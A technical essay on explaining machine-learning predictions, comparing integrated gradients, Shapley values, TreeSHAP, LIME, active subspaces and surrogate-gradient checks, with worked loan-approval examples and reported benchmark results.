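Merrill and colleagues worked at ZestFinance, a loan underwriting company, and wanted to address the requirement that lenders in the United States explain each decision. A lender may combine boosted trees with a neural network, then convert the combined score into the applicant's rank among all applicants to approve a fixed percentage of them. If the model is only a weighted sum, an analyst can explain the trees and the network separately and add the attributions. Adding them no longer works after the conversion to a rank, because that conversion is not linear.

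Generalized integrated gradients treat the whole system as one function. For example, let T be the output of the lender's tree and let the final score be (T + x₂)²/4, so that savings also have a smooth effect. On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score rises smoothly by 0.0625, jumps by 0.5, and then rises smoothly by 0.4375. Income receives the jump and savings receive the two smooth parts, so each feature gets 0.5 of the total change of 1.

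The published evidence for this use is limited because none of the experiments involved loans. On a toy data set with an added third feature, the method gave that feature no credit when it was noise and all the credit when it equalled the target. This is a reasonable check, but it covers only trees. The mixed ensembles combined trees and a neural network to classify forest cover, and rescaling the scores changed the ranking of the features. This test had no known correct answer, so it shows that the method runs on mixed models but not that its attributions are accurate.

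Merrill and colleagues also object that explaining rescaled scores with SHAP requires the features to be statistically independent. This objection applies to averages over background data; with a single baseline, neither method assumes anything about how the features are distributed. However, computing exact Shapley values for a mixed ensemble may require an output for every subset of features.

### Comparison with exact Shapley values

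For the lender's tree with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley value gives income and savings ½ each. Approval needs both features, so the output changes only when the second one switches to 1, and that feature gets all the credit. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over the orders splits the credit equally.

The path method's attributions of 1 to income and 0 to savings mean only that income is the last requirement the applicant meets when both grow from zero in proportion to their final values. This is informative if applicants really do progress that way. Otherwise, readers may wrongly conclude that savings don't matter, so the Shapley attributions are safer.

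The work needed to compute Shapley values for an arbitrary model grows exponentially with the number of features. TreeSHAP avoids this by using the structure of the trees. For T trees with L leaves and depth D, Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to TLD². With 100 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, that is about 230,000 basic steps per input.

TreeSHAP has two versions, which treat missing features differently. The interventional version fills in values from a reference data set. The path-dependent version follows both branches when a split uses a missing feature, and weights each branch by the number of training examples that took it. To compare them, suppose that 40 per cent of past applicants pass both of the lender's tests, 10 per cent pass only the income test, 10 per cent pass only the savings test and 40 per cent pass neither. The average output is then 0.4, and the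 output for the applicant at (1, 1) is 0.6 above it.

| Method | Compared with | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Past applicants | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree tests income first | Past applicants | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree tests savings first | Past applicants | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

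The trees in the last two rows make identical decisions for every applicant. Their attributions differ only because the tests are in a different order, which violates implementation invariance. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) nevertheless uses the path-dependent version, citing the argument that filling in features independently creates unrealistic inputs, which can make explanations open to manipulation. This concern is legitimate, but an explanation that depends on the order of the tests is of little use to an applicant.

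Li and colleagues also compute gradients for trees, in time proportional to the number of leaves. They differentiate with respect to the probability p_i that each feature i is present, rather than with respect to income or savings. If (0, 0) supplies the missing values, the expected output of the lender's tree is p₁p₂, which is smooth even though the tree is not. Its gradient is (p₂, p₁). Averaging this gradient along the line from p = (0, 0) to p = (1, 1) gives ½ for each feature, which is the Shapley value. The Shapley value is therefore also an integrated gradient, taken over the probabilities that features are present instead of over their values.

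Some recent algorithms compute this average numerically at a few well-chosen points. Li and colleagues report that the numerical error of Linear TreeShap, a faster relative of TreeSHAP, can be up to 10¹⁵ times larger than that of their version. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that the existing tree versions work only with path-dependent values, and it extends the idea to other models built from products of one-feature terms.

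### When to use a gradient for trees

Exact Shapley values are the better default for dividing a tree ensemble's prediction among its features. They are fast to compute, satisfy completeness, and require no step size or sharpness setting. An analyst who wants the attributions to depend only on the model's outputs should use the interventional version and state the reference data.

In a few cases, a gradient is useful enough to justify the extra choices it requires. A softened tree is useful for finding changes that would alter a decision, because each result can be checked on the original tree. Generalized integrated gradients work for a system in which trees feed into smooth components, if a straight path from the baseline makes sense. Exact smoothing over the leaves is useful for measuring sensitivity to errors of a known size, because that size sets the smoothing width. If the lender's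 income figures are typically off by 0.1, noise of that scale shows how sensitive the approval is to such errors.

A slope is sometimes the wrong form of explanation. For models with jumps, Gaudel and colleagues suggest a rule as an alternative to a wider neighbourhood. The lender's rule, income above 0.5 and savings above 0.25, is more informative to an applicant than any pair of numbers in the table. An ensemble of hundreds of trees has no rule that short, but it can serve as a surrogate. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that analysts fit tree ensembles to more complex models because Shapley values for trees take little computation. Such a surrogate needs no derivative, but it must still match the model it replaces.

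## Choosing the features in which the explanation is given

A gradient has one entry per feature, so changing the features changes the gradient, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Rewriting a model's internals without changing the function it computes leaves the gradient unchanged, a property called implementation invariance, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) also notes. The analyst therefore chooses the features of an explanation, and they need not be the model's inputs.

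### Units and the chain rule

Suppose new features u determine the old ones by x = Bu, where B is a table of numbers. A small step in u moves x by B times that step, and the output changes by the old gradient times the movement in x. Collecting terms gives

∇ᵤf = Bᵀ∇ₓf

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. For a change of units, this means multiplying each slope by the number of old units in a new one.

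If a model's output rises by 0.0004 per dollar of income and by 0.02 per year of age, age has the larger slope. Measuring income in thousands of dollars raises its slope to 0.4, so income then ranks first. The table also gives each feature's contribution, which is its slope times its change from a baseline, for an applicant who earns 5,000 dollars more than the baseline applicant and is ten years older.

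| Unit of income | Income slope | Age slope | Income contribution | Age contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.2 |

The contributions don't change, because the larger slope multiplies a smaller number. Butler and colleagues call this property affine scale invariance, and the uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients also uses it. Gradient times input lacks it when a conversion shifts the scale, as from Celsius to kelvin, because its implicit baseline stays at zero. With a slope of 0.1 per degree, a temperature of 20 °C gets a contribution of 2, while the same temperature in kelvin gets 29.3. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found this fault in image networks, where a constant shift in the inputs changed the maps of gradient times input but not the gradient maps. For integrated gradients, the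 result depended on the reference point and the type of shift.

The invariance holds for a fixed function, but a surrogate fitted after a change of units may be a different function. If income is in dollars, a kernel smoother with a single bandwidth treats a gap of 1,000 dollars as far larger than a gap of 40 years. If income is in thousands of dollars, it treats the same gap as smaller than a gap of two years, and so averages over different neighbours. The safest order is to put the features on a common scale, fit the surrogate, and then convert its slopes into the units the reader prefers.

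### Near-duplicate features

Rescaling keeps features separate, but B can also mix them. Suppose a lender has two records of each applicant's income, x₁ from the employer and x₂ from the bank, and uses the score 10x₁ − 9x₂. Let m be the average of the two records and d their difference, x₁ − x₂. Then x₁ = m + d/2 and x₂ = m − d/2, so the score is

10(m + d/2) − 9(m − d/2) = m + 9.5d

Both versions are correct, but the first is easy to misread as showing that income counts heavily in favour of approval in one record and heavily against it in the other. The slopes of 10 and −9 describe raising one record while the other stays fixed, but the records nearly always rise together, and a unit more in both adds only 1 to the score. If m has a standard deviation of 0.5 across applicants and d has one of 0.01, typical variation in m moves the score by 0.5 and typical variation in d moves it by 0.095.

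Contributions do not solve this problem. For an applicant at (1.5, 1.49) with a baseline of (1, 1), the contributions are 5 and −4.41 for the original features, but 0.495 and 0.095 for their average and difference. Both pairs add up to 0.59. The total contribution of all features that measure the same thing is a sensible summary because it doesn't depend on how the analyst mixes those features with one another.

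A surrogate fitted to past applicants may also give unreliable slopes for x₁ and x₂. In a linear fit, the standard error of the slope for d is 50 times that of the slope for m, because d varies a fiftieth as much. The slope for x₁ is half the slope for m, plus the slope for d. The slope for x₂ is half the slope for m, minus the slope for d. Almost all of the error in the slope for d therefore carries over to both, with opposite signs. One sample might give slopes of 10 and −9, and another −6 and 7, although both pairs sum to 1. An analyst with query access can determine the slopes by submitting applications with unequal records. The slopes then describe the lender's formula accurately, but for a kind of applicant that is very rare.

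### Features the model never receives

LIME's on/off features, such as words or image regions, form a vector z of ones and zeros. The model cannot read z, so the analyst also needs a map back from z to a real input. For text, the map deletes the words whose entries are 0. For an image, a pixel in region j gets the value

z_j × (original value) + (1 − z_j) × (off value)

and the surrogate is fitted to the model's output as a function of z.

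If z_j can take values between 0 and 1, as in s-LIME, the chain rule applies. The slope for region j is then the sum, over the region's pixels, of the model's slope with respect to each pixel times the difference between that pixel's original and off values. This is a sum of contributions, so it doesn't depend on the units of brightness.

Using regions as features also makes a Gaussian process surrogate practical for photographs. Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 regions per image on average with LIME's default segmentation (*What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, 2021). With two queries per region, each with that region partly faded, an image with 60 regions needs 120 queries and a 120 × 120 kernel matrix, rather than two queries for every pixel value.

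In other fields, the map from features back to the model's input can be harder to define. Baehrens and colleagues described molecules by counts of 142 substructures. Many molecules share the same counts, and some lists of counts correspond to no molecule at all. If a black-box model takes the whole molecular structure as input, an analyst can still fit a surrogate that predicts the model's outputs from the counts of existing molecules. But the surrogate gives the same output for all molecules with equal counts, so any difference between the model's predictions for them becomes noise in the fit. The surrogate's slope for a substructure also reflects where chemists usually attach that substructure, so the slope cannot predict the effect of adding it at a particular place.

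### The "off" value

The off value is a baseline, and it can change the result as much as any other baseline. Suppose a region has two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.4, and a linear model has slopes of 3 and 1 for them. With black (0) as the off value, the region's contribution is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.8. With the region's mean colour (0.6) as the off value, the contribution is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4.

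By default, LIME switches a region off by filling it with its mean colour. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an important region may then receive almost no credit, because switching it off barely changes it. The segmentation makes this worse because it is designed to find patches of nearly uniform colour. Filling with black causes the same problem for dark regions, as in the blackbird example. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, on a handwritten digit, LIME gave zero credit to a black corner where a linear model had large coefficients.

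Covering regions with grey or black patches also creates images unlike any in the classifier's training data. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) therefore proposes LIME-G, which uses a generative model to fill the removed regions. The explanation then compares each region with a plausible replacement. If the generative model redraws the missing part of a dog, the classifier's output will change little, and the region will seem unimportant.

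### Where the regions are cut

Cai and Wunder object to superpixels because image networks rely on edges and contours, and segmentation cuts along them. This may split a contour among several regions, each of which also contains irrelevant pixels.

Garreau and Mardaoui calculated how much the choice of regions can affect LIME's coefficients. Their detector outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise, and switched-off regions are replaced with black. If the shape lies within one region, LIME gives that region a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. If it crosses p regions and the bandwidth is large, each of them receives about 1/2^(p−1), however little of the shape it contains. A shape cut into four pieces therefore gets four coefficients of about 1/8, which add up to only half of the detector's output. As a result, a shape split across regions can rank below a less important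 one that fits inside a single region.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports further problems with noisy images, partly hidden objects and patterns such as zebra stripes, and lets the user draw the regions by hand. This can help a doctor who wants to know about a particular lesion, but the result depends on which regions the user outlines. RISE generates small random masks instead of using fixed regions. It enlarges the masks by interpolation, so they have soft edges and can combine to highlight features of any shape.

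### LIME on regions and integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for a linear model and any bandwidth, LIME's coefficient for a region equals the sum, over the region's pixels, of slope times change. For a nonlinear model, the counterpart is the sum of integrated gradients over each region, with the off image as the baseline.

The approximation to LIME was tested on 1,000 images per data set by comparing the five regions that each method ranked highest. The overlap is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

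| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share between two and three of their five regions, whereas random choices among 60 regions would give an overlap of about 0.05. The coefficients themselves differed considerably. The link is therefore close for simple networks but loose for large ones.

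LIME and integrated gradients give different values because LIME switches regions on and off separately, while integrated gradients fades them all together. With a large bandwidth, LIME's coefficient for a region is the model's average output when that region is on minus its average output when it is off, with each of the other regions on half the time. In a smooth version of the four-piece detector, where the output is z₁z₂z₃z₄, integrated gradients gives each piece 1/4 and LIME gives it 1/8. For random forests, the two methods' values are no longer related, since integrated gradients is zero and LIME is not. When gradients are available, integrated gradients needs only about 20 evaluations, compared with LIME's default of 1,000 queries.

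### Searching with an occluding patch

Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, use even fewer features. They cover part of the image with a grey square and record how far the class probability falls. The surrogate's three features are the square's two coordinates and its size, instead of the image's 150,528 pixel values.

The method fits a Gaussian process to the recorded drops and uses it to choose the next square by expected improvement, a rule that favours squares where the predicted drop is large or very uncertain. After 200 queries, the mean of the Gaussian process serves as the saliency map. Trying all eight square sizes at every position of a 224 × 224 image would take 401,408 queries.

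Mokuwe and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, a standard image network. They scored each map by the share of its total saliency that lay inside a box around the object. The method scored better than both a search over a grid of squares and a method that optimises a mask with gradients, and it was comparable to several methods that use the network's internals.

The surrogate does save queries, but the score measures whether the map lies on the object, and a network may also rely on the background. The squares were 50 to 150 pixels wide and covered 5 to 45 per cent of the image, so the maps are broad blobs, which score well when a dog fills the middle of the picture. The surrogate also scored higher than the grid search, which is odd because both measure the same drops. Smoothing by the Gaussian process may have made the map tidier without making it a more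 accurate account of the network.

The map's values are drops in probability rather than gradients. Differentiating the surrogate would show where to move the square to increase the drop. This is useful for the search, but it is not an attribution to pixels.

### Directions found from gradients

An analyst can also let the model's gradients determine the features. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, average the outer product of the gradient with itself over many inputs:

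C = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

C is a d × d matrix whose entry for features i and j is the average product of the slopes of f along those features. Its diagonal entries are average squared slopes, so positive and negative slopes don't cancel there as they would if the gradients themselves were averaged. The eigenvectors of C are the new features. Each eigenvalue equals the average squared slope of f along its eigenvector, so if a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are small, the model responds mainly to a few combinations of inputs. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span the active subspace.

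For the lender's probability of approval, the gradient is p(1 − p) times (2, −1) at every applicant. C is then a positive number times

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | −2 |
| Debt | −2 | 1 |

The leading eigenvector is (2, −1)/√5 = (0.894, −0.447), and the other eigenvalue is zero, so the model has one effective feature. Moving along the other eigenvector, (0.447, 0.894), adds two units of debt for each unit of income and leaves the model's output unchanged. Constantine and colleagues point out that when a function depends on a single combination of inputs, one non-zero gradient anywhere is enough to identify that combination. Even the tiny gradient at the saturated applicant, (5, 1), would be enough.

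These directions also depend on the units. If income is measured in units a tenth of the size, the leading eigenvector becomes (0.196, −0.981), and debt appears to be the dominant feature. The eigenvector still describes the same combination of income and debt, because only one eigenvalue is non-zero. When several are non-zero, changing the units can change the combinations, so the features need to be on a common scale before the eigenvectors are computed.

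In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; published in *Science* in 2024 under a different title), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues argue that neural networks learn such directions during training. They compared C with WᵀW, where W holds the weights of the network's first layer, and found a correlation of at least 0.97 on four tasks with photographs of faces. Gradients alone can therefore reveal much of what the first layer of such a network has learned.

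Their lipstick experiment shows a practical use. A network detected lipstick with 90.79 per cent accuracy, but the diagonal of C, which holds the average squared slope for each pixel, was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eye region marked by C lowered it by 27.22 points. This is good evidence that the network relied more on the eye region than on the lips, because it comes from changing the inputs and measuring the network's behaviour, although equal-sized regions would have made the comparison fairer.

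When a black-box model's gradients are unavailable, the analyst can average the outer products of a surrogate's gradients instead. In *Sequential Learning of Active Subspaces*, Wycoff, Binois and Wild (2019) derived a formula for this average, C, under a Gaussian process, so the surrogate's gradients need not be sampled. As with averages of squared slopes, uncertainty inflates the result, so directions that the queries have not explored can look active. Wycoff and colleagues use the formula to choose new queries that reduce this uncertainty.

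Gaussian processes work poorly with more than a few dozen inputs, but projecting the inputs onto a good set of directions reduces that number. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) alternates between fitting a Gaussian process and estimating the directions. It first fits a Gaussian process to all the inputs and extracts the leading directions. It then fits a better Gaussian process along those directions and uses the chain rule to convert its slopes back to the original inputs, which gives the next estimate of the directions. The first fit still has to be reasonable, so the method suits problems where the number of inputs is not extreme.

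The eigenvectors describe the model over many inputs. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) uses them to explain a single prediction by multiplying the input's deviation from the average by the square root of C and scaling the result to length 1. This weights each eigenvector by its importance to the model and by how far the input deviates from the average in that direction. In the loan model, every applicant with an above-average score gets (0.894, −0.447), and every applicant with a below-average score gets (−0.894, 0.447).

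Hui and colleagues motivate their method with the function x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1). The gradient is (1, −1), while integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the gradient. They accept that (1, 1) is correct as a list of contributions, since each feature adds 1 to the output of 2. But moving the input along (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged, so it is not a direction in which to change the input. The integrated gradients result also depends on the axes. If the features are the difference and the sum of x₁ and x₂, integrated gradients attributes 2 to the difference and 0 to the sum. Their method, like the plain gradient, gives a consistent direction when the axes rotate.

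They tested it on networks that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, ten months ahead from 2,162 inputs. The table gives the scores for one extreme event and one convolutional network, where the best possible score is 1. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines.

| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Smoothness in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
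| Hui and colleagues' method | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The attribution score measures whether the forecast stays the same when only the part of the input that lies along the explanation is kept. This treats every explanation as a direction, so it penalises integrated gradients, whose explanations are not meant to be directions. Averaging over the training data also makes robustness easier to achieve. The more persuasive test used the climate simulation that had supplied the training data. Nudging the simulation along the explanation generally produced a strong El Niño ten months later, and nudging it the opposite way could prevent one.

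### Concepts and frequencies

Eigenvectors may not mean anything to a person. In 2018, Kim and colleagues proposed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which starts from a human concept such as stripes. The analyst collects images with stripes and random images without, records an inner layer's activations for each image, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The slope of the "zebra" score along this vector is positive if moving the activations slightly toward "stripes" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the slope is positive.

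TCAV requires the model's internals, and its result depends on the coordinates of the inner layer, which don't affect input gradients. Suppose the score has a gradient of (2, −1) with respect to two inner units and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The slope is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Halving the second unit's activation and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the gradient becomes (2, −2), the vector perpendicular to the same boundary becomes (0.6, 1.6), and the slope becomes −2. Using the difference between the average activations of the two sets as the concept vector avoids this problem. If that difference is initially (0.6, 0.8), the rescaling changes it to (0.6, 0.4) and the slope stays at 0.4.

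Someone with only query access can turn a concept into an on/off feature by editing the input, for instance by submitting the same photograph with and without stripes. The result depends on how well the edit isolates the concept.

Frequencies are a natural choice of features for sound and other signals, where a single sample means little. Suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ and the signal is (1, −1, 1, −1). Relative to silence, each sample contributes 1, which suggests four equally important moments. If the features are instead waves of different frequencies, the entire contribution of 4 comes from the fastest alternating wave, which is the pattern the model detects.

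A Fourier transform describes a whole signal with such waves, while wavelets are short waves, each with a position in time. The simplest wavelets take averages and differences of neighbouring samples, like m and d for the two income records. In both cases B has perpendicular columns of length 1, so transforming the gradient gives the slopes for the new features. An analyst cannot convert integrated gradients in this way, because each contribution also includes the change in its feature as a factor. The analyst has to transform the changes first and then compute the contributions.

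With query access, the analyst can damp one frequency band at a time, which requires estimating one slope per band. Low frequencies are usually enough for a rough map of an image, but they cannot represent the model's response to fine texture.

### Sentences as features

Text models accessed through an interface usually return only text, so the analyst has no gradient or score to fit. Individual words are also awkward features, since deleting one can make a sentence meaningless. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence of the prompt as a feature and estimates which ones influenced a chosen sentence of the response.

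The surrogate is a network that assigns an "energy" to each prompt-response pair. It is trained on the language model's past answers to give low energy to genuine pairs and high energy to mismatched ones, including prompts paired with responses by people or other models. A second network, the interpreter, gives every prompt sentence a value between 0 and 1. It is trained to select a small set of sentences that fits the chosen response sentence, while the remaining sentences do not. A threshold on the values determines which sentences are selected.

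Rezaee and colleagues use the surrogate's derivatives only to train the interpreter, so these values are not gradients. A value of 0.8 for a sentence does not mean that the response would change by 0.8 units as the sentence is gradually removed.

They tested the selections on short biographies that two small open models wrote from lists of facts. They ran each model on the selected sentences alone and then on the remaining ones, and measured how strongly each new text implied the original sentence. The table gives the score for the selected sentences minus the score for the remaining ones, so higher is better.

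| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME on sentences, using only output text | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching text between prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME did better than the trained interpreter on both models. Rezaee and colleagues also state that their method outperforms the models' own explanations, but this is true only for Llama. Gemma's explanation of its own output scored higher than every other method in the table.

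The claimed advantage is fewer queries. Training takes 20,000 queries and each explanation after that takes none, while LIME used 1,000 per prompt, so training saves queries after 20 prompts. But the prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so removing one sentence at a time would take about 15 queries per prompt. Compared with that method, training would save queries only after some 1,300 prompts. Random variation in a model's answers would raise the number of queries that method needs, though probably not to 1,000 per prompt.

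A surrogate trained on finished texts learns which sentences go together, but a prompt sentence may fit a response without having influenced it. The Parzen window had the same weakness in the handwritten-digit experiment. LIME tests a sentence's influence directly by removing it and running the model again.

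## Testing whether the surrogate's gradient matches the model

A surrogate can match a model's outputs closely and still have very different slopes. Suppose the lender's score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁) and the surrogate is 2x₁ − x₂. The two scores never differ by more than 0.01, so the surrogate would pass an output check with that tolerance for every applicant. But the derivative of the sine term is 10 cos(1000x₁), so the model's slope with respect to income (x₁) swings between −8 and 12 while the surrogate's stays at 2.

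### When close values imply close slopes

The slopes can differ this much only because the ripple curves so sharply. Let e be the surrogate minus the model, ε the largest absolute value of e, and M the largest absolute second derivative of e along one feature. If e has slope s at some point, the slope needs a distance of at least s/M on either side to fall to zero, and over that stretch e changes by at least s²/M. Since e stays between −ε and ε, it can change by at most 2ε, so

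s ≤ √(2εM)

This is the simplest case of the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality, which *Interpolation of derivatives and ultradifferentiable regularity* (2023) states for derivatives of any order. For the ripple, M is 10,000, which gives a bound of 14.1. The true maximum is 10.

The lender's probability of approval is much smoother, and its second derivative with respect to income never exceeds 0.385. If the surrogate's second derivative stays within the same limit, M is at most 0.77, and an error of 0.01 in the values allows a slope error of up to 0.124, almost a third of the true income slope of 0.393 at (1, 1). The bound is proportional to the square root of the value error, so halving it requires cutting the value error to a quarter. At the edge of the region where the analyst compared outputs, the argument can use points on only one side, and the bound rises to 2√(εM), or 0.175.

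An analyst can calculate the surrogate's curvature but has to assume a limit on the model's, since a finite number of queries can't rule out fluctuations between the queried points. No such limit exists for a decision tree. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that local explanations in general add information about a model only if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

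With noisy data, slopes are also harder to estimate than values. For a function of one feature with a bounded second derivative, the best methods need about 6 times as many observations to halve the error in the values, and 32 times as many to halve the error in the slope. Many methods, such as kernel smoothers, also need a different amount of smoothing for the slope. Liu and Li (2022), in *Optimal plug-in Gaussian processes for modelling derivatives*, proved that a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel can use the same settings for the function and its derivatives, and the error in each still shrinks at nearly the best possible rate as data is added. This is not true of smoothing splines or local polynomials. *On the Estimation of Derivatives Using Plug-in Kernel Ridge Regression Estimators* (2020) gives a similar result for kernel ridge regression, whose fitted curve is the posterior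 mean of a Gaussian process. Both results assume a smooth true function, so they are a reason to prefer a Gaussian process for smooth models but not for models with steps.

*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate both a continuously differentiable function and its derivatives as closely as desired. If the model is continuously differentiable, a surrogate that closely matches its gradient therefore exists, but training on outputs alone may not produce it.

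### A point or a neighbourhood

The right slope for the rippled score depends on the size of the change the reader has in mind. Raising income by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, to within 0.02 because of the ripple. The surrogate's slope of 2 predicts this well, but the exact slope at the applicant's present income might be −8, which would predict a fall of 0.8.

If the target is the smoothed gradient, a good fit of values is enough, with no assumption about curvature. Applying the output-times-noise formula to the difference between the surrogate and the model shows that their smoothed gradients differ in length by at most

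(root-mean-square difference in outputs)/σ

where the analyst measures the difference on noisy copies with the same σ. (The bound covers the length of the difference vector, so it limits errors in direction too.) The ripple's root-mean-square value is 0.007, so at σ = 0.1 the smoothed gradients differ by at most 0.07. The bound also holds for models with jumps.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put this dependence on the neighbourhood at the centre of a general framework. They treat an explanation as a simple function g, usually linear, that minimises

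E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where ξ is the random change made to the input x₀ and ℓ measures the mismatch between g and the model. Eight common methods fit this form. C-LIME uses Gaussian noise and squared error in the outputs. SmoothGrad uses the same noise but matches gradients, and the plain gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks. Integrated gradients matches gradients along the line from a zero baseline, and LIME switches features on and off. Two methods can therefore disagree about a prediction without either having made a mistake.

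Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the permitted kind can achieve over the whole input space. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least D. For f(x) = x² between −1 and 1, the best straight line is the constant 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5, so D is 0.5. The tangent at zero is nearly perfect near zero but is off by 1 at both ends.

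The proof is less demanding than the theorem's name suggests. It works by taking the input where the explanation is least accurate and defining a neighbourhood that includes it. That input may be far from any the reader cares about. Still, the theorem means that no method can be called the most accurate without specifying a neighbourhood, so an analyst should choose the target neighbourhood before testing a surrogate.

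### Six tests, in order

| Test | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out agreement near the input | A surrogate that does not follow the model's outputs there | Wrong slopes that barely affect those outputs |
| Predicted and observed change for small steps | Wrong slopes in the directions tried | Wrong slopes in other directions |
| Repeated fits with new samples | Too few queries | Errors common to every fit |
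| Bandwidth sweep | Slopes that depend on the neighbourhood's width | Structure finer than the narrowest width |
| Completeness residual | Wrong values at the input or baseline, and numerical error | A wrong division among the features |
| Trial on a model with a known gradient | Faults in the procedure | Differences between that model and the real one |

The first five tests query the model itself. It makes sense to start by checking whether the surrogate's outputs match the model's, because a surrogate that fails this test needs refitting before its gradients are worth checking.

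### Held-out agreement near the input

The analyst queries the model at new inputs and compares its outputs with the surrogate's. Han and colleagues knew of no LIME implementation that sets data aside for this test, so a surrogate fitted to few samples can seem more accurate than it is.

When a surrogate is tested, the distance of the test points from the input matters as much as whether they are new. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on two interleaved half-moons of points and chose 50 inputs on its decision boundary. For each, he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 noisy copies and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.0536 overall but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the input. Only 4.3 per cent of the test copies were that close, so they hardly affected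 the overall figure. A nearly straight surrogate has trouble matching a curved boundary, but people often want explanations for inputs there.

A surrogate with a small error can still be poor if the outputs hardly vary. With noise of 0.1 around the applicant at (1, 1), a surrogate that predicts 0.731 for everyone is typically off by only 0.044, yet its gradient is zero. Burger therefore also reports skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the squared error of a constant prediction. Skill averaged 0.742 overall and 0.258 close to the input.

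Skill also gives a rough estimate of the error in the surrogate's slopes. If the model and the surrogate are both nearly linear over the neighbourhood, with equal noise in every feature and the right intercept, then 1 minus the skill is the squared length of the slope error divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Even a skill of 0.9 leaves a slope error about 32 per cent as long as the true gradient. Reducing that to 10 per cent requires a skill of 0.99.

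The test inputs should also be ones that could occur in reality. When Burger added Gaussian noise to five features of US census records, about 73 per cent of the altered records broke physical constraints, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Drawing the test inputs from nearby real records produced no violations.

### Predicted and observed steps

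An analyst can test the slope directly by moving the input a short way along the surrogate's gradient. The analyst queries the model one step forward and one step back, halves the difference between the two outputs, and compares the result with the change the surrogate predicts for one step.

Suppose the analyst fits a linear surrogate to the lender's probability at (1, 1), with noise of scale 0.5 and enough queries to make sampling error negligible. The surrogate's slopes are (0.347, −0.174), while the exact gradient is (0.393, −0.197).

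| Length of step | Observed change | Predicted by the exact gradient | Predicted by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.220 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.440 | 0.388 |

The surrogate's prediction is 12 per cent too low for the shortest step. For the longest step, it is 5 per cent too high, compared with 19 per cent for the exact gradient's prediction. Whether the surrogate passes the test depends on which step length matters to the analyst, who should therefore try several.

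Steps along the surrogate's own gradient can't reveal that the surrogate leaves out a feature. For example, a surrogate with slopes of 0.393 for income and 0 for debt has a gradient that points along income, where its predictions are correct. A step of 0.1 in debt reveals the error, because the surrogate predicts no change but the model's probability falls by about 0.02.

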